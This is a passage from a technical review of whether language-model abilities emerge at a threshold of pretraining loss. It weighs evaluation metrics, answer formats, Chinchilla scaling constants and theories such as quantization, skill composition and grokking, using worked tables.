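The score would be useful as a warning only if someone showed, on tasks with different thresholds, that it reaches some value a consistent distance before accuracy starts to rise. MMLU and C-Eval can't be used to test this because accuracy on both starts to rise at a loss of about 2.2. The average probability of the correct option is a more promising signal. It rises only if the model is using the question, and it is less noisy than accuracy when the probabilities are all close to 25%. If they typically differ from 25% by 5 percentage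 points, the standard error of the average over MMLU's 14,042 questions is about 0.04 points, compared with 0.37 for accuracy.

#### The disagreement over LaMDA

Schaeffer and colleagues had themselves used the Brier score on BIG-bench results from Google's LaMDA models, and the emergence seen with multiple-choice accuracy disappeared. Du and colleagues reply that the four tasks shown have two, two, four and five options, so guessing should score 0.25, 0.25, 0.1875 and 0.16 if Schaeffer and colleagues divided each score by the number of options. Du and colleagues assume this division because one of the scores would otherwise be implausibly low. If they are right, only the largest model does better than guessing, and the smooth improvement before it took place among models that could not do the tasks. The results would then support abilities that appear late as much as abilities that improve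 gradually.

### Wrong options become more probable too

Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022) made a similar case against emergence in *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*. They found that as Meta's OPT models scaled, the perplexity of the correct options on BIG-bench improved smoothly on almost all the tasks. They also concluded that, with some exceptions, perplexity on held-out text reliably predicts how an OPT model behaves, whatever its size. This second finding supports the loss-based view, although the first seems to count against thresholds.

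Du and colleagues respond that the perplexity of correct options is the wrong quantity, because a model chooses correctly only when it gives the right option more probability than the wrong ones. For example, a model that has learned only that capitals are cities will give both "Madrid" and "Paris" more probability than before when asked for the capital of Spain, but this doesn't help it choose between them. Xia and colleagues had seen the perplexity of wrong options fall too, separating from that of correct options only at the end of training.

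The same thing happens with grammar. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) used pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, to test an OPT model over the course of its training. It counted a pair as correct if the grammatical sentence had the lower perplexity. Early in training, there was generally no gap in perplexity between the two sentences.

A smooth fall in perplexity on the right answers neither refutes nor establishes a threshold. The gap in perplexity between right and wrong options might grow gradually from a very small value, and averaging over thousands of questions could show whether it does.

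Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, measured how much the wrong options matter. They took five model families and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks, and followed the calculation of accuracy step by step:

1. Take the log-probability of the correct option, out of everything the model could have written.
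2. Convert it to an ordinary probability.
3. Divide by the total probability of all the options on offer, so that they add up to 1.
4. Give a mark if the correct option has the highest probability.

For each question, they calculated how closely the score at each step tracked training compute across a model family. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 at the first step. The second step leaves the rank order unchanged. After the third, only about 40% of questions were still above 0.75, and the fourth reduced the correlations further. The other benchmarks followed a similar pattern.

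Scores become harder to predict when they depend on the wrong options as well as the correct one. Suppose the correct one of four options has a probability of 0.4. The model is right if the other three have 0.2 each but wrong if one of them has 0.6, so the 0.4 alone doesn't determine whether it is right. In the models tested, probability on the wrong options usually rose along with probability on the correct one, but it could vary by several orders of magnitude for any given probability on the correct option.

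Switching to a Brier score barely helps, since it also depends on the probabilities given to the wrong options. This qualifies the advice in the 2023 paper, which Schaeffer co-wrote, that continuous metrics are probably better for forecasting. It also supports Du and colleagues' criticism of Xia and colleagues' metric. But the correlations are between compute and scores on single questions, whereas Du and colleagues compared loss with the average score on a whole test. That average can follow loss closely even when scores on individual questions are erratic.

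### Is part of the threshold about answering with letters?

In the usual MMLU format, a model is given a question and four options marked A to D, and must produce the letter of the right option. This requires matching the answer to its letter as well as finding the answer. A cloze format removes the matching step. In the prompts printed in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024), the model is given only the question followed by "Answer:", and the researchers compare the probabilities it assigns to the text of each option. If models learn to match answers to letters late, some of the flat stretch in MMLU scores could be a delay in learning the format.

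*LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) gives fairly direct evidence of such a delay. It tracked when a model in training could produce facts in different formats. The model began to succeed at sentence completion at 70,000 training steps, at open questions at 85,000, at multiple choice at 99,000, and at checking whether a statement is true much later.

However, the delay may correspond to only a small drop in loss. Multiple choice took about 41% more training than completion. In Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, training on 41% more text reduces the part of the loss caused by limited data by about 9%. If that part were 0.25 nats, it would fall by only about 0.02 nats, which is too little to move a threshold far.

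Other results suggest that letter scores poorly reflect what a model is learning. *Arabic Stable LM* (2024) tracked a 1.6-billion-parameter model's scores on an Arabic counterpart of MMLU during pretraining, and the model's developers concluded that the cloze format measured improvement more reliably. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) compared models' MMLU scores with how well they compress text, which is another way of expressing loss. The relationship was markedly weaker with the default format than with cloze. The same paper cites a finding by Bi and colleagues that adding multiple-choice questions to the training data raises MMLU scores without improving results on tasks in other formats.

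Solved examples in the prompt can also affect the score. *Models Know Models Best* (2026) compared letter and cloze formats across several tasks and found that how much the examples help depends on both the task and the format. Adding examples doesn't change the model or its pretraining loss, so a low score in one set-up doesn't necessarily mean that the model lacks the ability.

Du and colleagues included solved examples in the prompts for both MMLU and RACE, and the early rise in RACE scores suggests that their models could handle this format to some extent. The format may still account for part of the delay on MMLU. A model with a weak grasp of the answer letters might answer correctly when the passage contains the answer, but not when it is also unsure of the fact.

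Rescoring the same checkpoints on MMLU in the cloze format would test whether the lettered answer format produces the threshold. If accuracy still began to rise near a loss of 2.2, the letters would have little to do with it. If the rise began earlier, at a loss of 2.5, the format would account for much of the threshold. Cloze scoring also has faults, since longer or rarer wordings get lower probabilities whether or not they are right, and a model can't sensibly score "both of the above" when the other options aren't in the prompt. But these faults would affect all the checkpoints, so they should not make the improvement start suddenly.

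### Seeing progress near chance level

Another way to look for hidden progress is to stretch the scale, usually with the logit, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the score. On this scale, going from 0.1% to 1% is as large a step as going from 50% to 91%. This makes small early gains visible on a task like GSM8K, where guessing scores practically zero.

On a four-option test it does not, unless someone first corrects for guessing. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest. Its accuracy is

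p = 0.25 + 0.75k

If k rises from 0.1% to 1%, accuracy rises from 25.08% to 25.75%. The logit of accuracy rises by only 0.04, and it can never fall much below −1.10, the logit of 25%. Guessing therefore keeps the line nearly flat in this range, whether or not the model is learning. The correction for guessing is k = (p − 0.25) / 0.75, where p is accuracy. The logit of k rises by 2.3 over the same interval.

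Du and colleagues' threshold formula already makes this kind of correction by setting the score expected from guessing to zero. It also implies that k is exactly zero above the threshold, so the logit of k should fall towards minus infinity as the loss rises towards 2.2, whereas without a threshold it would keep falling gradually.

In practice, accuracy is too noisy to show the difference. With 14,042 questions, the standard error of k is about half a percentage point, so k has to reach roughly 1% before it can be distinguished from guessing. About half the models that only guess will score below 25% by chance, which makes k negative and its logit undefined. Detecting a k of 0.1% would take about 1.3 million questions. PassUntil does not help, because repeated attempts at a four-option question soon succeed by chance, and Hu and colleagues limit the method to tasks where guessing scores zero.

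## Does plotting ability against loss remove emergence or move it?

Plotting ability against loss instead of model size moves the threshold. If a family of models starts to answer exam questions at a loss of 2.2, it also starts to do so at some model size, which depends on how much text the models trained on. Du and colleagues derived this size for the simplest case, in which every model trains on the same number of tokens.

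### From a loss threshold to a size threshold

They start from a scaling law for a fixed number of tokens:

L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α

Here N is the number of parameters, L∞ is the loss that an infinitely large model would reach with that many tokens, and N₀ and α are fitted constants. Performance leaves chance level when the loss falls below the threshold η, so the condition is

L∞ + (N₀/N)^α < η

Subtracting L∞ from both sides gives

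(N₀/N)^α < η − L∞

Raising both sides to the power 1/α gives

N₀/N < (η − L∞)^(1/α)

and solving for N gives

N > N₀ (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

Plotted against model size, performance is therefore flat up to this value of N and rises beyond it, which is the pattern Wei and colleagues called emergent. The derivation only works if η is greater than L∞, because otherwise no model is large enough to reach a loss of η.

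L∞ depends on the amount of training text. The formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, shows how. With the number of tokens D held fixed, L∞ is E + B/D^β, and N₀^α is A. The size threshold becomes

N = [A / (η − E − B/D^β)]^(1/α)

and the same equation solved for tokens is

D = [B / (η − E − A/N^α)]^(1/β)

Both describe the same curve, which contains every pair of model size and token count D that gives a loss of exactly η. The single size threshold is the point on this curve at one particular value of D.

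### A worked example

With the published constants (E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34, β = 0.28), a threshold of 2.2 is 0.51 nats above the floor, so the penalties for limited model size and limited data must add up to 0.51. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the size penalty is 0.308, which leaves 0.202 for the data penalty. Lowering the data penalty to 0.202 takes about 660 billion tokens. The table gives the same calculation for Du and colleagues' other two model sizes and for 3.5 billion parameters, the size that reaches 2.2 with the least compute.

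| Parameters | Penalty for size | Left for data | Tokens needed | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0.308 | 0.202 | 660 billion | 5.9 × 10²¹ |
| 3.5 billion | 0.231 | 0.279 | 210 billion | 4.3 × 10²¹ |
| 6 billion | 0.192 | 0.318 | 130 billion | 4.7 × 10²¹ |
| 32 billion | 0.109 | 0.401 | 56 billion | 1.1 × 10²² |

Below about 340 million parameters, the size penalty alone exceeds 0.51, so no amount of text is enough. Data has a similar limit of about 24 billion tokens, below which no model is large enough.

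Model size varies 21-fold across the table and tokens 12-fold, but compute varies only 2.5-fold. Near the combination that uses the least compute, a larger model needs proportionally fewer tokens, so compute hardly changes. This may be why compute seemed a reasonable measure of progress while developers kept their models fairly close to the efficient ratio of tokens to model size.

#### How far to trust the numbers

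These figures illustrate the shape of the trade-off and are not estimates for real models. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their constants using a different corpus and tokenizer from those behind the 2.2 threshold, so losses from their formula can't be compared directly with it. The formula predicts a loss of 2.15, below the threshold, for a 6-billion-parameter model trained on 250 billion tokens, but the one Du and colleagues trained stayed near chance on all four late-starting tasks. For models trained on 300 billion tokens, as GPT-3 was, the formula puts the size threshold at about 2.5 billion parameters, but the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 did not beat chance on MMLU.

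The constants have also changed. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points from a published plot and refitted the formula. They found that the original paper had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which raises the data penalty by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. They also found that the original fitting procedure had stopped before it reached the best values, which the original researchers later confirmed. The new fit gives E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. The next table shows what each set of constants implies for a threshold of 2.2.

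| | Published, rounded | Published, unrounded | Refitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens for 1.5 billion parameters | 660 billion | 480 billion | 1.5 trillion |
| Tokens for 6 billion parameters | 130 billion | 90 billion | 110 billion |
| Tokens for 32 billion parameters | 56 billion | 39 billion | 40 billion |
| Smallest possible model | 340 million | 360 million | 820 million |

The 1.5-billion-parameter model is affected most. The higher floor leaves only 0.38 nats above it, and the model's size accounts for 0.31 of them. Because only 0.07 nats remain, a small change in the constants makes a large difference to the number of tokens the model needs.

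Other researchers have had to refit the formula for other text. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) did so for C4, a collection of web pages, and found that the best model for Gopher's compute budget would have 70 billion parameters, whereas the original formula gives 40 billion. The fitting method is still widely used, according to *Ambiguous Fits* (2026), but the formula may not be the best one, since a rival had smaller errors in most of the comparisons in *Skaling* (2026). A different formula would give the equal-loss curve a different shape.

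The formula also describes completed training runs, and Hoffmann and colleagues warn that loss measured partway through a longer run is higher than the loss of a run that ends at the same token count. A 1.5-billion-parameter model being trained on 3 trillion tokens would therefore cross the threshold later than the table shows.

### What the new axis removes

If Du and colleagues had plotted MMLU scores against model size, the checkpoints of each large model would have formed a vertical stack, starting at 25% and ending higher. That plot would not show whether 1.5 billion parameters are enough for the ability. Plotted against loss, the same checkpoints lie along one curve. Most of the scatter between model sizes disappears, and so does the impression that an ability needs a particular size.

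*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) describes this as a shift to loss as the primary independent variable. If every model in a family is trained on the same number of tokens, the shift only relabels the axis, because each size has one loss and the plot can be converted back to size. For models that differ in both size and tokens, it is a stronger claim, because a single number replaces two. If the constants in the first table are right, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on 660 billion tokens and a 32-billion-parameter model trained on 56 billion would have the same loss, and so should get the same MMLU score. The shared curves in the experiments support this claim, which algebra alone can't establish.

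The same reasoning suggests caution about large surveys that plot models by size. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) describes one by Sun and Wang, who analysed 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 models on six harder ones. Sun and Wang found no sharp transition on any of the twelve, which included MMLU and GSM8K. But the survey mixed models trained on very different amounts of text, so their size thresholds would differ, and averaging over them could produce a smooth curve even if every model family had a sharp transition. It also included models that had further training after pretraining. The result is good evidence against a universal size threshold, but little evidence for or against a loss threshold.

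### What it keeps

Suppose that performance P is flat above the threshold and starts to rise at a steady rate below it. Its slope on a logarithmic size axis follows from the chain rule:

dP/d(ln N) = f′(L) × dL/d(ln N)

With tokens fixed, Hoffmann and colleagues' formula gives

dL/d(ln N) = −α × A/N^α

which is the size penalty multiplied by −0.34. On the flat side of the threshold, f′(L) is zero, so the slope on the size axis is zero as well. On the other side, neither factor is zero, so performance has a slope there too. The kink is still present, at the size that corresponds to a loss of η.

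This holds for any smooth, strictly monotonic change of axis whose slope is not zero at the threshold. Without the slope condition, the kink could vanish. For example, if performance were plotted against x, where x³ = η − L, the new curve would be level at the threshold and have no kink. Power laws like the one above never have a slope of zero, so switching between size and loss can't remove the kink.

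Plotting against loss can't create a kink either. GSM8K scores may rise exponentially from a very low level. If so, the curve has no kink whether plotted against loss or size, however late the improvement appears to begin. If performance rises from chance so gradually that its slope starts at zero, there is also no kink, but the flat stretch still ends at the size that corresponds to the threshold loss.

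#### The same curve can look steep or gradual

The second factor in the chain rule changes how steep the rise looks. Doubling the number of parameters removes about 21% of the size penalty, which lowers the loss by 0.065 nats at 1.5 billion parameters, 0.040 at 6 billion and 0.023 at 32 billion.

Suppose again that accuracy rises in a straight line from 25% at a loss of 2.2 to 60% at 1.75, or about 78 points per nat. In a family trained on 660 billion tokens, the ability appears at 1.5 billion parameters, and doubling the model size from there adds 5 points. In a family trained on 56 billion tokens, it appears at 32 billion parameters, and doubling the size adds less than 2 points. Accuracy depends on loss in the same way in both families, but when plotted against model size, it looks nearly three times as steep in the first.

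Developers can also steepen the curve by training larger models on more text. At 6 billion parameters, doubling both size and tokens reduces the loss 2.4 times as much as doubling size alone. Wei and colleagues note that many model families available in 2022 used the same number of training examples at every size, so those families' results aren't directly comparable with results from families that scale size and data together.

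Plotting ability against loss instead of model size can make a rise look steeper. Berti and colleagues cite results from Ganguli and colleagues on three-digit addition, where a 6-billion-parameter model scored 1%, a 13-billion-parameter model 8% and a 175-billion-parameter model 80%. Per doubling in size, the second rise is about three times as steep as the first. If these were GPT-3 models trained on 300 billion tokens, Hoffmann and colleagues' formula would give them losses of about 2.13, 2.09 and 2.00, and the second rise would be about five times as steep as the first per nat of loss. Each doubling lowers loss less for large models, so a loss axis places them closer together.

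### Is the definition too broad?

Read literally, Du and colleagues' loss-based definition covers every ability a model gains during pretraining, because a model with random parameters can't do anything useful.

Plotting ability against loss also leaves open what score counts as having an ability. If someone decided that 30% on MMLU was enough, even a smooth curve would cross that score at a specific loss, and only models with a lower loss would be said to have the ability.

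The flat stretch in the formula distinguishes MMLU from TriviaQA, so "emergent" here mostly means having such a stretch. But the formula doesn't specify how long the stretch must be. TriviaQA may have its own threshold at a loss above the plotted range. If so, MMLU would be special only because its threshold falls within that range.

A more useful definition would require performance on a task to stay at chance over a stated range of loss while performance on other tasks improves. This would fit the surprising finding that exam scores stayed flat while trivia scores rose. It would also make emergence a matter of degree, since a task could start improving slightly later or much later than others.

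Even a truly flat average might hide changes on easier and harder questions. Berti and colleagues describe work by Wu and Lo, who sorted MMLU questions into ten groups by difficulty. As models grew, they at first got worse at the harder questions, while at the easier ones they improved, declined and then improved again. These trends partly cancelled out, so overall performance looked flat. Wu and Lo plotted scores against scale, and the pattern may differ when plotted against loss. If it doesn't, the formula describes the average well but is wrong about most of the questions, because it assumes that performance doesn't change above the threshold and only improves below it. Du and colleagues could check this by splitting their existing MMLU results by difficulty.

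Berti and colleagues raise a different objection, that the evidence is correlational. They suspect that low loss and new abilities have a common cause. This is a fair criticism of treating the formula as an explanation. Model size and training text determine both loss and performance, so a formula can relate the two accurately even if neither causes the other. But if the formula is used only as a definition, loss just has to be a reliable marker of new abilities.

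### A kink is weaker than a jump

Berti and colleagues describe performance in these experiments as improving "abruptly" once the loss falls below the threshold. Du and colleagues themselves wrote that it "gradually climbs", which describes a kink in the curve. In the straight-line illustration, a model with a loss of 2.15 would score about 29% on MMLU, which is above chance, but few people would say the model had gained the ability to pass exams.

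In an earlier, stronger account of emergence, Wei and colleagues described performance that stays near random up to a critical scale and then becomes "substantially above random". They called this a phase transition, meaning a dramatic change that nobody would have foreseen by studying smaller systems. Schaeffer and colleagues criticized the same two features, sharpness and unpredictability.

The loss-threshold results give only limited support for the claim that emergence is sharp. Improvement starts at a definite loss but is gradual from there. The comparison with physics can still hold, since some phase transitions are gradual in the same way. When iron cools past a critical temperature, for example, its magnetisation grows continuously from zero. But a reader who takes "phase transition" to mean a leap in ability would misunderstand what Du and colleagues found.

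Plotting against loss does less to remove unpredictability, at least before the threshold. Exam scores that are flat against size are also flat against loss, so extrapolating them still doesn't predict the later rise, as Du and colleagues acknowledge. Prediction improves once a model has crossed the threshold, because a gradual climb is easier to extrapolate than a jump. If models of all sizes share one curve, a small model trained for long enough can also show the loss at which a larger one will start to improve, which the size-based definition did not allow.

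Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), whose view Berti and colleagues largely adopt, think researchers should not be arguing about the shape of the curve. They would call an ability emergent only if researchers could identify a new, simpler mechanism inside the model that explains the behaviour without reference to individual parameters. By that standard, a kink in the curve does not establish emergence, whatever the x-axis measures, but researchers can use a kink at a loss of 2.2 to choose which checkpoints to compare when they look for such a mechanism.

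## Why would an ability wait until loss reaches a certain value?

Pretraining loss averages over every token in the text, but a single task, such as long division, depends on very few of them. An explanation of loss thresholds therefore has to show why task scores stay flat at first, and why they start to rise at the same average loss in models of different sizes.

### What one skill does to the average

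Suppose a skill matters for only 0.1% of tokens, such as the digits that complete a sum. Before a model learns the skill, its loss on those tokens is 3.0 nats, so it typically gives the right token a probability of about 5%. Afterwards, the loss is 0.5 nats and the probability is about 61%. The table uses invented numbers to show how this changes the average loss across all tokens.

| | Loss on the other 99.9% of tokens | Loss on the skill's tokens | Average loss |
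|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, before learning the skill | 2.2000 | 3.0 | 2.2008 |
| Model A, soon afterwards | 2.1990 | 0.5 | 2.1973 |
| Model B, without the skill | 2.1965 | 3.0 | 2.1973 |

Learning the skill lowers the average loss by 0.0025 nats. According to Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, a 6-billion-parameter model with a loss of 2.2 would get the same reduction from about 3% more text, or 4 billion tokens. Du and colleagues' checkpoints are about ten times that many tokens apart, so the drop would be indistinguishable from the general decline in loss.

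The definition of loss allows two models to have the same average loss when only one has a particular skill, because the other can be slightly better at everything else. If models with equal loss do have the same abilities, it must be because training tends to produce those abilities in the same order.

Some evidence suggests that smooth loss curves hide sudden gains. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) grouped pieces of text whose loss changed in similar ways during training. They found groups that matched recognisable breakthroughs in ability, in both artificial arithmetic and ordinary English. They argue that such breakthroughs are frequent but that averaging the loss conceals them.

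*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) gives an example from BERT, an older language model that fills in missing words. When training suppressed one internal structure, the model learned to use word sequences of different lengths in separate breakthroughs, starting with the longest, while its loss on held-out text fell smoothly.

### Skills learned in order of usefulness

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes that what a model learns comes in indivisible pieces, called quanta. A quantum could be a fact or a method, such as continuing a numerical sequence. A model either has a given quantum or doesn't, and it learns the most frequently useful quanta first.

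In the simplest version, each token depends on one quantum. The share of tokens that depend on the kth quantum, p_k, is proportional to k^−(α+1), so later quanta are rarer. The loss on a token is b before the model learns the relevant quantum and a afterwards. Once the model has learned the first n quanta, its average loss is

L_n = a + (b − a) × (p_{n+1} + p_{n+2} + …)

The sum in brackets is the share of tokens whose quantum the model hasn't learned. It shrinks roughly as n^−α, so the average follows a smooth power law even though the model learns each quantum suddenly.

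This implies a loss threshold. The model learns quantum k when n reaches k, and its loss is then L_k. Model size and training tokens affect how far n gets, but neither appears in the formula for L_k, so a large model and a small one would learn the same quantum at the same loss.

Each quantum has its own threshold, which depends on how often it is useful in the training text. Exam questions and maths problems would share a threshold only if they depended on the same quantum or on equally common ones. However, the thresholds get closer together as loss falls. With α = 0.34 and a floor of 1.69, the values from Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, the number of quanta learned grows by 78% between losses of 2.25 and 2.15. Two unrelated skills could therefore easily both appear at "about 2.2". They could just as easily appear together at a lower loss, where the thresholds are even closer, so this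 doesn't explain why the value is 2.2.

The model fits MMLU less well. Michaud and colleagues expect sudden improvement when a task depends on one quantum or on several with similar frequencies, and gradual improvement when the frequencies vary widely. MMLU's questions range from common knowledge to professional law, so scores should rise gradually over a wide range of loss. They would stay flat only if every question also required a skill learned late, such as matching answers to letters.

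#### Evidence for separate skills

Michaud and colleagues first tested the idea on 500 artificial tasks. In each, a small network received a string of 100 bits and had to determine whether three particular bits contained an odd or even number of ones. Some tasks appeared much more often than others. Loss on each task stayed level and then dropped, roughly in order of frequency, while the overall loss fell smoothly. But sudden learning was likely from the start, because knowing two of the three bits doesn't help in this kind of task, whereas real skills may allow partial progress.

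They then measured Pythia models of different sizes on about 10 million tokens of ordinary text. On some tokens, loss dropped at one model size, but on most it improved at several. They suggest that most tokens depend on several quanta, but acknowledge that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation.

Existing scaling laws provide another test of the quantization model. If loss falls with model size as a power law with exponent α, the exponent for data should be α/(α + 1). Hoffmann and colleagues' α of 0.34 implies a data exponent of 0.25, but they fitted 0.28. The gap is larger in the refit by Besiroglu and colleagues, with a predicted exponent of 0.26 and a fitted one of 0.37. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quantization model also usually underestimates how quickly loss improves with training steps. Skills could still be discrete, but the assumption that language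 models learn them independently, at a rate set by frequency alone, probably needs changing.

### Tasks that need several skills at once

To solve a maths word problem, a model must understand the question, choose the right operations and carry them out. If a problem needs four skills and each works 30% of the time, independently of the others, the model solves 0.8% of such problems. At 60% per skill it solves 13%, and at 90% it solves 66%. The arithmetic is the same as for the 20-token answers, but here the failures come from missing skills and not just from strict scoring. Accuracy improves slowly at first and then faster, but is never truly flat.

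Arora and Goyal (2023) developed a mathematical version in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*. They begin with excess loss, which is the loss above the minimum set by the unpredictability of text. If that minimum is 1.69, a fall in loss from 2.3 to 2.2 removes 4% of the total loss but 16% of the excess.

Failures of understanding contribute to this excess. One of their examples is the sentence "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." If a model is asked who feared violence and assigns equal probability to the two groups, its loss is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. All of that loss is excess, because a human reader knows that "they" means the councilmen.

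The theory treats each passage of text as requiring k skills, drawn at random from a long list. Because the skills are assigned at random, a model that makes mistakes on only a small share of all passages must, for most skills, also make mistakes on only a small share of the passages that require that skill. Arora and Goyal use this to prove a minimum level of competence on most skills. They then treat every combination of skills as a skill and show that the guarantee for single skills at a given excess loss also holds for pairs at half that excess and for groups of four at a quarter of it.

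With a loss floor of 1.69, the theorem's guarantee for single skills at a loss of 2.2 would hold for pairs of skills at about 1.95 and for groups of four at about 1.82. Tasks that combine more skills should therefore improve later, and a shared threshold would suggest that tasks combine similar numbers of skills. The theorem guarantees only a minimum, so actual models may do better.

Arora and Goyal connect the first signs of improvement with loss falling below some threshold. But their theorem guarantees nothing at higher losses, where a model may already have some competence. They prefer the term "slow emergence" for what happens on most tasks.

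The theory also assumes a link it would need to explain here, that mistakes on comprehension questions closely track a model's average excess loss. The invented example calls this link into question. Arora and Goyal allow for separate bodies of text, such as mathematics and everyday writing, but say their theory cannot predict how quickly loss falls within each.

#### Do simple skills come first?

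In *What do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) directly tested the order in which models learn tasks. They wrote 53 simple tasks and 38 combinations of them, such as turning "run" into "running" and then putting it in capitals. They followed open models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, over up to the first trillion tokens of training.

In 54 of 76 cases, the models learned a combination no earlier than its components. In 19 they learned it before one component, and in 3 before both. If each combination had two components and the models learned the three skills in random order, with no ties, the combination would come last only a third of the time. The result suggests that models tend to learn simpler skills first, but not always.

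The models also learned the tasks in similar orders. When Liu and colleagues ranked the tasks by when each model first reached 80% accuracy, the correlation between two models' rankings averaged 0.81 and was never below 0.64. It was 0.87 for two models from the same developer, one trained on a code-heavy mixture and the other mainly on natural language. The agreement was much weaker when the researchers set the accuracy threshold relative to each model's own best score.

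The loss-threshold account depends on models learning skills in a common order, because this would prevent most cases like models A and B. But Liu and colleagues measured progress in training tokens. Two models could learn skills in the same order and still have quite different losses when they learned each one.

### Is it like grokking?

Du and colleagues draw an analogy with grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples, while its score on new ones stays low, sometimes for most of the training run, and then rises steeply. Researchers have mostly seen grokking in small networks trained repeatedly on a limited set of problems, such as sums.

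Grokking shows that real improvement can follow a long plateau in performance. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* calls it arguably the strongest evidence that abilities can appear abruptly during training. A related assumption in the quantization model is that a network needs a minimum number of relevant examples before it learns a quantum.

Pretraining is different because most documents in Du and colleagues' corpus appeared only once. A model could still memorise common sums like 7 + 8, which occur in many documents. It could later learn a general method, which it would need for rare sums such as 2534 + 7261. Comparing its loss on common and rare sums during training would show whether this happens.

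Even then, the analogy gives no reason for a threshold in average training loss. In grokking, training loss is already close to zero long before the improvement, so it doesn't mark when the improvement begins. There is also no reason to expect performance on exam questions and maths problems to improve at the same time.

### A late ability in a controlled experiment

*Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* looks more closely at why an ability might arrive late. The researchers built sequences of points in five-dimensional space, each with its own fixed rule, a rotation or reflection that turns one point into the next. They cut several sequences into pieces, mixed the pieces together and put a label before each piece to show which sequence it came from.

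When a label appears a second time, the model has to resume the labeled sequence where it left off. It needs the label to predict the first point, but after seeing that point, it can work out which sequence has resumed without the label.

The researchers trained four sizes of Transformer, from 212,000 to 10.7 million parameters, and followed several abilities:

- Predicting the first sequence in the input improved gradually.
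- Starting afresh on a new sequence improved sharply after about 2 million training examples in the 2.4-million-parameter model.
- Continuing a resumed sequence from its second point onwards also developed early.
- Using the label to predict the first point came last. In the same model, it began after about 15 million examples when the input contained one earlier sequence and about 25 million when it contained five.

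The four models mostly gained each recall ability at about the same loss, whatever their size. Identical settings can't explain this agreement, because the researchers used different learning rates and batch sizes for the models. However, they judged the agreement only from plots.

The two recall abilities use different mechanisms. When the researchers swapped the label for that of another sequence, the model's first prediction went wrong, but its later ones hardly changed. For each ability, they also removed as many of the model's internal connections as they could without losing that ability. One ability needed 200 connections and the other 40, with none in common.

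This may explain the delay. Recognising a sequence from its points works almost everywhere, so it removes most of the error that would push the model to learn a better method. Using the label matters mainly for one point in each piece. The researchers suggest that a good enough early method can slow the development of a better one.

They found a similar gap when the open language model OLMo-2 7B translated Spanish into English after seeing two examples. When the examples used the labels "X" and "Y", the model could produce the first token of a translation only after about 50,000 training steps, whereas accuracy on the second token was higher and rose more gradually. The gap disappeared with the labels "Spanish" and "English". The model could already translate, but couldn't yet infer from the "X" and "Y" examples that translation was the task.

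The ability to infer a task from examples could give several unrelated tasks the same threshold, because a model without it would fail all of them. This is a more likely explanation than the tasks happening to be equally difficult, but it wrongly predicts that improvement on RACE would also start late.

### When progress on some questions hides losses on others

Wu and Lo (2025), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, found that a score can stay flat at first because models get worse at hard questions while getting better at easy ones, and the two changes cancel out. This challenges the assumption, shared by all the explanations so far, that a flat score means little relevant change. Wu and Lo tested 56 models and scored each question by the probability of the correct option relative to the other options. They called a question hard if models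 below the emergence threshold did badly on it.

The pattern appeared on six multiple-choice tasks, including MMLU. Overall accuracy began to increase sharply at about the point where scores on both groups started rising together.

Wu and Lo suggest that, on hard questions, models may at first learn a misleading shortcut. One such question asks where heat "doesn't flow" according to the second law of thermodynamics. On average, smaller models gave 29% to an option that would be right without the word "doesn't", and only 18% to the correct one. For the easy questions, Wu and Lo point to double descent, a known pattern in which a growing network improves, gets worse through overfitting and then improves again.

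A bias towards certain options might explain both trends more simply. One of the easiest questions asks what share of Americans supported the Social Security Act in 1935. Smaller models gave 44% to option A, "90%", though probably few of them had learned the answer. Because Wu and Lo sorted questions by the smaller models' scores, a question counts as easy if its answer matches those models' biases. If a shared bias first strengthens with size and then weakens, scores will rise and then fall on these questions and do the reverse on the others. Shuffling the options and sorting the questions with a separate set of models would test this.

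Under either explanation, the end of the flat stretch would mark a real change, because gains on some questions would no longer be offset by losses on others. But cancellation can't explain the flat stretch on the maths problems. GSM8K scores are close to zero before they start to rise, so the model has almost no correct answers to lose on easier questions while it improves on harder ones.

### Does chance decide which models get an ability?

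These explanations attribute the timing of learning to the task and the training text, but the random starting values of a model's parameters may matter too. Zhao and colleagues found that training runs of the same scale can split into groups with and without an ability. Averaging such runs can produce a gradual curve even if each model learns abruptly, because the share of runs that succeed may change with scale. Michaud and colleagues had only one run per model size in their Pythia data, so they note that sharp drops in loss on individual tokens could be noise.

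Whether successful and unsuccessful runs differ in pretraining loss matters a great deal for the threshold account. If everything else is equal, the successful runs must have slightly lower loss, because the skill lowers it. In the invented example, the difference is 0.0025 nats, far too small to see on a plot where the threshold is "about 2.2".

If the unsuccessful runs had clearly higher losses, perhaps by 0.05 nats, they might not have reached the threshold yet, and it could still be the same for every run. If the two groups had practically the same loss, no single value of η would separate them. Loss would then give only the probability that a model has the ability, and Du and colleagues' formula would describe an average over runs. Training the unsuccessful runs for longer would help distinguish these cases by showing whether they gain the ability at the same loss as the others.

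## Do models trained on the same data to the same loss have the same abilities?

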